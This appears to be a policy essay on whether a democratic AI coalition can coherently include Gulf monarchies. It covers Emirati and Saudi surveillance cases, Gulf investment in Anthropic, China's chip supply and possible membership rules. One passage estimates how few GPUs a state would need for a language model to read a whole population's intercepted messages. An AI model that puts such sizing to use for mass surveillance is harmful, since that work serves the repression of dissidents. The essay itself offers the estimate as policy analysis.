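The premise about abuse covers autocracies in general, so if it is true of China, it should also be true of the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which Freedom House and V-Dem put in the same category. Someone who wants the Gulf monarchies in the coalition could reply that they will have too little power for their politics to matter, because they would only buy the coalition's technology and host its infrastructure while others run it. Or they could reply that Gulf rulers can be trusted with more power, but then their objection to a Chinese lead can't simply be that China is an autocracy.

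Anthropic focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because it considers that regime the most able to use advanced AI to entrench itself. This claim is about capability, so it weakens slightly with each large computing cluster that a Gulf government can access.

How much an autocracy's membership strains the coalition's claim to be democratic depends on what its rulers get. A shareholder without votes gets profits. The host of an American-run data centre can tax it, inspect it, cut its power or, at worst, seize it. A government that imports its own chips can use them on its own people straight away, without approval from anyone abroad.

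### Surveillance in the Gulf

The best-known Emirati case involves Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist. In 2016 he received text messages that promised information about torture in Emirati prisons if he followed a link. He passed them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that the link would have installed Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Reuters later reported that former American intelligence officers working for the UAE had also targeted him. An Emirati court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018 over his social media posts.

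In December 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government used ToTok, a popular messaging app, to follow users' conversations and movements. The Associated Press then found that the app's sole registered shareholder was G42, the Emirati company that can import AI chips without a licence until April 2027. ToTok denied spying on anyone.

Saudi Arabia has punished online speech even more harshly. In 2022 a court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison for her activity on Twitter, where she had followed and reposted dissidents. Later rulings cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025.

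These cases involved spyware, hired hackers and ordinary prosecutors, so they reveal more about what the governments want than about how they use advanced AI. But a state that intercepts everyone's messages still has to read them, and a language model could do that cheaply. The UAE has about 11 million residents. Suppose the state can intercept 5,000 tokens a day from each of them, or nearly 4,000 words, and has a model with 70 billion weights read everything. Reading takes about two operations per weight for each token:

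11 million × 5,000 × 2 × 70 billion = 7.7 × 10^21 operations a day

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, so roughly 225 of them could do the job, though analysing video would take many more. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let one buyer import more than seven times as many as those 225 chips each year. Limits on giant clusters would therefore not prevent this kind of surveillance.

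AI could also entrench rulers by replacing the people who work for them. The Emirati president wants to use AI agents for half of federal operations. These agents may well issue permits faster, but unlike human officials, they will not resign in protest or leak documents. It is unclear how much this would change in the UAE, whose rulers face no organised opposition and can deport most of the population. It might matter more in Saudi Arabia, where citizens are a majority and the state employs many of them.

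### The Cold War precedent

Democracies have often worked with dictators against a worse threat. NATO's founding members affirmed democracy and individual liberty in the preamble to the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, yet one of them, Portugal, was a dictatorship under António Salazar. Portugal owned the Azores, where the United States wanted airfields. The United States also protected South Korea and Taiwan for decades while they were autocracies, and both later became democracies. On this view, the UAE is clearly the lesser evil. It has little more than a million citizens and could not dominate the world with AI even if its rulers wanted to.

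This is a good reason for democracies to have autocratic allies, though it does not make the alliance democratic. The strength of the reason also depends on how badly they need the ally. The Azores mattered because of their location, but the United States can build data centres elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. They found that one in the UAE would be worth only about 3.5 per cent more over its life than one in the United States, largely because Emirati projects take about 22 months from approval to first operation and American ones about 24.

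Their estimate leaves out the war with Iran. When they added a six-month delay, higher construction costs and annual war-insurance premiums, the UAE fell 1.7 per cent behind the United States. They call the model's conclusions tentative because much of the data is private, but the UAE would have to be far more valuable than this to count as indispensable. Its help in the war is a better argument for alliance, and BIS cited that help when it upgraded the country. But this is a stronger reason to sell the UAE air defences than AI chips.

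The democratic argument also weakens the precedent. South Korea's military rulers gave way in 1987 after mass protests, when they could not be sure that a crackdown would work. If AI lets a ruler govern without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, as the premise about abuse assumes, democracies may not be able to count on today's autocratic partners becoming democratic. A partner can also change for the worse. When the Shah of Iran fell in 1979, the new government inherited 79 F-14 fighters that the United States had sold him.

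### Would China supply them instead?

China can't supply chips on the scale the Gulf wants, although David Sacks and other supporters of the Gulf deals argue that it will do so if the United States refuses. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If Nvidia sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s in 2026, Huawei's output would be equivalent to about 800,000, less than half of what Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE alone to hold by January 2028.

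Each chip China sent to Abu Dhabi would also leave its own developers with one fewer, because, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note, China has more than enough land and power to run every chip it can plausibly make.

The argument is stronger for small systems. A Chinese company could easily supply a Gulf interior ministry with a few hundred chips, cameras and a freely available model. Refusing to sell American chips would therefore do little to protect Saudi or Emirati dissidents, although it would keep American companies from helping to surveil them.

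American policy affects how credible an alternative supplier China is for the Gulf. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China can export older chips because American chips, some of them smuggled or rented, meet much of its domestic demand. The sales of Nvidia's H200 to China that President Trump approved in December 2025 make that outcome more likely. Approving them weakens the administration's argument that it should sell to the Gulf because of Chinese competition.

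### Conditions on membership

A more hopeful defence holds that membership will change how Gulf governments behave. The 2024 entente asked countries outside the inner group mainly to support its foreign policy. Amodei's June 2026 essay asks for more. The coalition would start with democracies, then admit countries "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those he proposes for the United States, which include:

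- Courts or other lawful authorities could stop fully autonomous weapons, and the government could not use such weapons on its own population.
- The state could no longer get around privacy law by buying personal data in bulk.
- Anyone facing adverse government action would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

The UAE would fail this test now and could pass it only by changing how it is governed. A court's power to switch off a drone army protects nobody if the ruler controls the judges. Amodei also says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with common rules on how members police their people.

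Still, Gulf governments do respond to outside pressure. G42 dropped its Chinese hardware when that became a condition of getting American technology. Saudi Arabia released Loujain al-Hathloul, who had campaigned for women's right to drive, three weeks after President Biden took office promising a harder line, but it barred her from leaving the country. Qatar, under scrutiny before the 2022 football World Cup, changed its law so that migrant workers no longer needed an employer's permission to change jobs, though human rights groups complained about weak enforcement.

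The published terms of the AI deals include no comparable demand, and the Gulf states' overall record has hardly changed. Freedom House gave the UAE 17 points out of 100 for 2020 and 18 for 2025. Saudi Arabia's score rose from 7 to 9, and Qatar's stayed at 25. In July 2024, three months after Microsoft invested in G42, an Emirati court sentenced 43 people to life in prison in a mass trial of activists and gave Mansoor another 15 years. Amnesty International counted at least 345 executions in Saudi Arabia that year, then the most in decades, and the number rose again in 2025.

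This doesn't prove that partnership with the United States made repression worse, since nobody knows what would have happened without it. It is also weak evidence on whether stricter terms would work. Washington asked G42 to break with China, and G42 largely did, but Washington has made no public demand about dissidents.

### Hosting and funding without control

Perhaps the Gulf monarchies' politics do not matter as long as these states control neither the models nor the companies that develop them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host country does not automatically control the models that foreign companies train there, and that any model running in a local data centre will fall behind without updates from its developer. Investors can also be denied control. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic's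 founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special class of share. The Emirati fund MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority could not outvote them.

But the same Carnegie paper notes that a host can require cloud companies to work with local partners and keep data in the country, and can bargain harder once they have sunk money into a site. A host that could credibly threaten to take even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power offline could cause real damage. Whether the United States would have more leverage over the hosts than they have over it remains disputed.

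American policy towards the UAE has gone beyond hosting. Emirati government agencies can own AI chips and choose what to run on them, subject to a few restrictions, such as those on use in weapons programmes. No American operator controls those chips, so none can act as a check on how the ruler uses them.

Where the Gulf monarchies are really subordinate, the argument holds because democracies keep the lead. But that subordination also excludes the monarchies from the coalition in every sense that matters politically. A state that hosts data centers but has no say over their use is not much of a partner, and Gulf rulers have made clear that they want computing power of their own.

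### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

In July 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the Washington Post that the future of AI would be either democratic or authoritarian, with no third option. The following May, the company launched OpenAI for Countries, the programme that began with Stargate UAE. OpenAI said the programme would spread "democratic AI", by which it meant that people would be free to choose how they used AI, governments could not use it to amass control, and companies would compete in a free market.

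Under OpenAI's definition, AI can be democratic in an undemocratic country, because the definition depends on what people and governments can do with the AI. ChatGPT gives people in Dubai a source of information that their government did not write. But Emirati law punishes online insults to the state and its rulers, so a resident who asks ChatGPT about the ruling family may not be able to publish the answer safely.

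The part of the definition about governments is the hardest to satisfy, because the announcement of Stargate UAE included no political condition. The word "democratic" describes OpenAI's home country, and perhaps the values OpenAI tries to build into its models, better than it describes the agreement.

### Anthropic's Gulf investors

Amodei was franker about the problem, at least in private. In a July 2025 Slack message obtained by WIRED, he told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

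The American Bazaar reports that Anthropic had earlier declined Saudi money. But Emirati state money was already invested in the company. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, a company linked to the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala bought about $500 million worth.

Amodei's main reason was capital. He thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He had opposed building large training clusters in the region because he thought it was dangerous for authoritarian governments to control the AI supply chain. But other companies were going ahead, which put Anthropic at a disadvantage. He hoped that purely financial investment would offset part of this. He admitted that the prospect of more money later could give the investors some soft power. He proposed to take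 what Anthropic could get without further concessions and to refuse if the investors asked for more.

Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called this an "ethical reversal". The term fits Amodei's position on taking Gulf money, but he had not changed his mind about data centres.

Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round soon afterward, in September 2025, and MGX invested the following February. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that MGX gained when Anthropic went public. Those gains bear out the memo's prediction that the investment would enrich the Gulf's rulers.

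It is less clear whether Anthropic needed the money. Mowshowitz calculates that by October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it could probably have managed without the Gulf's share until then. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. In July 2025, Amodei was running a much smaller company and could not have known how easily it would raise money elsewhere.

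His public essays of 2026 distinguish between money and machines in much the same way. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote that January in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes. The essay ranks China first among the actors who might misuse powerful AI, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Amodei worries less about those non-democratic countries than about China because they do not develop leading models themselves, but he warns that they could seize the machines and use the AI on them for their own ends.

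In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and a slower pace of development, and that democratic governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. An American company's cluster in Abu Dhabi would belong in both negotiations, because the company is based in a democracy and the cluster is in an autocracy.

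Someone can coherently believe that it is dangerous for an autocracy to host AI but tolerable for it to profit from AI, though Biddle accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. The weak point in this position is that an autocracy can use its profits to buy AI chips. If MGX sold its shares, its gain of about $20 billion would pay for 800,000 H100s at $25,000 each, and BIS has said it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

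### If the United States does not stay democratic

The argument assumes that the leading democracy will remain one. The United States' score on V-Dem's index fell more in 2025 than in any other year on record. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, also thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

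The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the four tools of oppression that worry Amodei: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda wholly illegitimate for a democracy, but accepts that the other two have some defensive uses.

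His company soon had to defend part of that position. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and denied planning to do either. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reported in March that the department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

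A coalition could check its leader. Forethought recommends sharing the most advanced systems among several stakeholders, and allied democracies with their own courts and parliaments could refuse to help an American president who was abusing AI. Gulf rulers would be a much weaker check because they depend on the president for chips and weapons, and they have no elected parliament or free press to push them to object.

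### How the label sounds to countries left out

Including the Gulf monarchies also makes it harder to convince outsiders that the coalition is democratic. Brazilian companies now need licences for chips that Emirati ministries can import freely, so Brazilians have reason to be sceptical if Americans tell them the coalition exists to defend democracy.

American officials often describe their goal as dominance. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments on the administration's AI Action Plan, Vivek Chilukuri sees a tension between claiming dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. He notes that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies. A shared commitment to democracy might reassure them, but only if they believe it is sincere.

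Losing credibility may do the coalition little practical harm. Thirty-five governments, most of them democracies, signed the statement on AI at the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, and the presence of Gulf monarchies did not deter them. They seem to have come mainly for investment and technology. Credibility would matter more if the coalition asked its members for sacrifices, such as giving up exports to China, because voters would want to know what the sacrifices were for.

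### Three consistent positions

Someone who finds the current mixture unsatisfactory can make it consistent in at least three ways, which give autocracies very different rights.

| Position | Buying chips | Hosting the largest clusters | Owning shares in AI developers | A say in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies only | Few or none | No | No | No |
| Security alliance | Yes, for reliable partners | Yes, where the site is safe | Yes | Yes, for those who contribute |
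| Graded membership | Yes, within limits | No | Yes, without control | No |

Limiting the coalition to democracies keeps the original argument intact, and the economic cost looks bearable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. At that rate, the UAE's 20-month lead over Germany, the slowest of their ten countries, is worth about $900 million. Moving a project from Abu Dhabi to Texas or Finland would cost far less. Democracies also have plenty of capital. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

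Admitting only democracies would create greater political difficulties. The coalition would have to decide whether India qualifies and, given V-Dem's ratings, whether the United States does. American companies would have to return Gulf money or find other buyers for the Gulf's shares. Washington would lose whatever influence it has over the Gulf's use of AI, and Chinese firms would gain customers, even if only for small systems. Even Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want a coalition of democracies, would keep working with the Gulf but avoid relying on it too heavily.

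The coalition could drop the claim to be democratic and call itself a security alliance. American policy is already close to this, since neither the AI Action Plan nor Pax Silica requires members to be democracies. The alliance could admit the UAE openly and judge every member by how reliable it was and whether it threatened others. It would still need to decide which sites were safe enough for data centres, because Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target them to harm their rivals.

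Giving up the democratic claim would also weaken the case against China. The coalition could no longer object to a Chinese lead on the grounds that China is an autocracy, and would have to show that China is more aggressive than its own members. That would be hard to show with the Gulf monarchies as members. Saudi Arabia led a long and destructive war in Yemen, and the UAE is alleged to have armed the Rapid Support Forces, a militia accused of genocide in Sudan. UN experts have found the allegations against the UAE credible, but the UAE denies arming the group.

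**Graded membership** lets autocracies buy chips and invest, but keeps the largest clusters and the decisions in democracies. The AI Diffusion Rule came fairly close to this for the Gulf by capping each country's chips and limiting the training of advanced models there. Graded membership fits the argument about the lead well, because a government with 50,000 chips is unlikely to overtake one with millions. But officials would have to keep raising the limits as chips improved, and each revision would give companies and Gulf governments a chance to lobby for more.

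Limiting the number of chips would not prevent repression at home, since a few hundred may be enough to read a small country's messages. Graded membership would therefore also need rules on use, such as the Diffusion Rule's ban on using chips for "repression of democracy", and inspectors whom the host government could not turn away. Gulf rulers might reject these terms because they want to host the largest clusters and control their own computing power. Washington would also have to withdraw some of what it has already granted, since the campus in Abu Dhabi is under construction and its American operators have open-ended permission to import chips.
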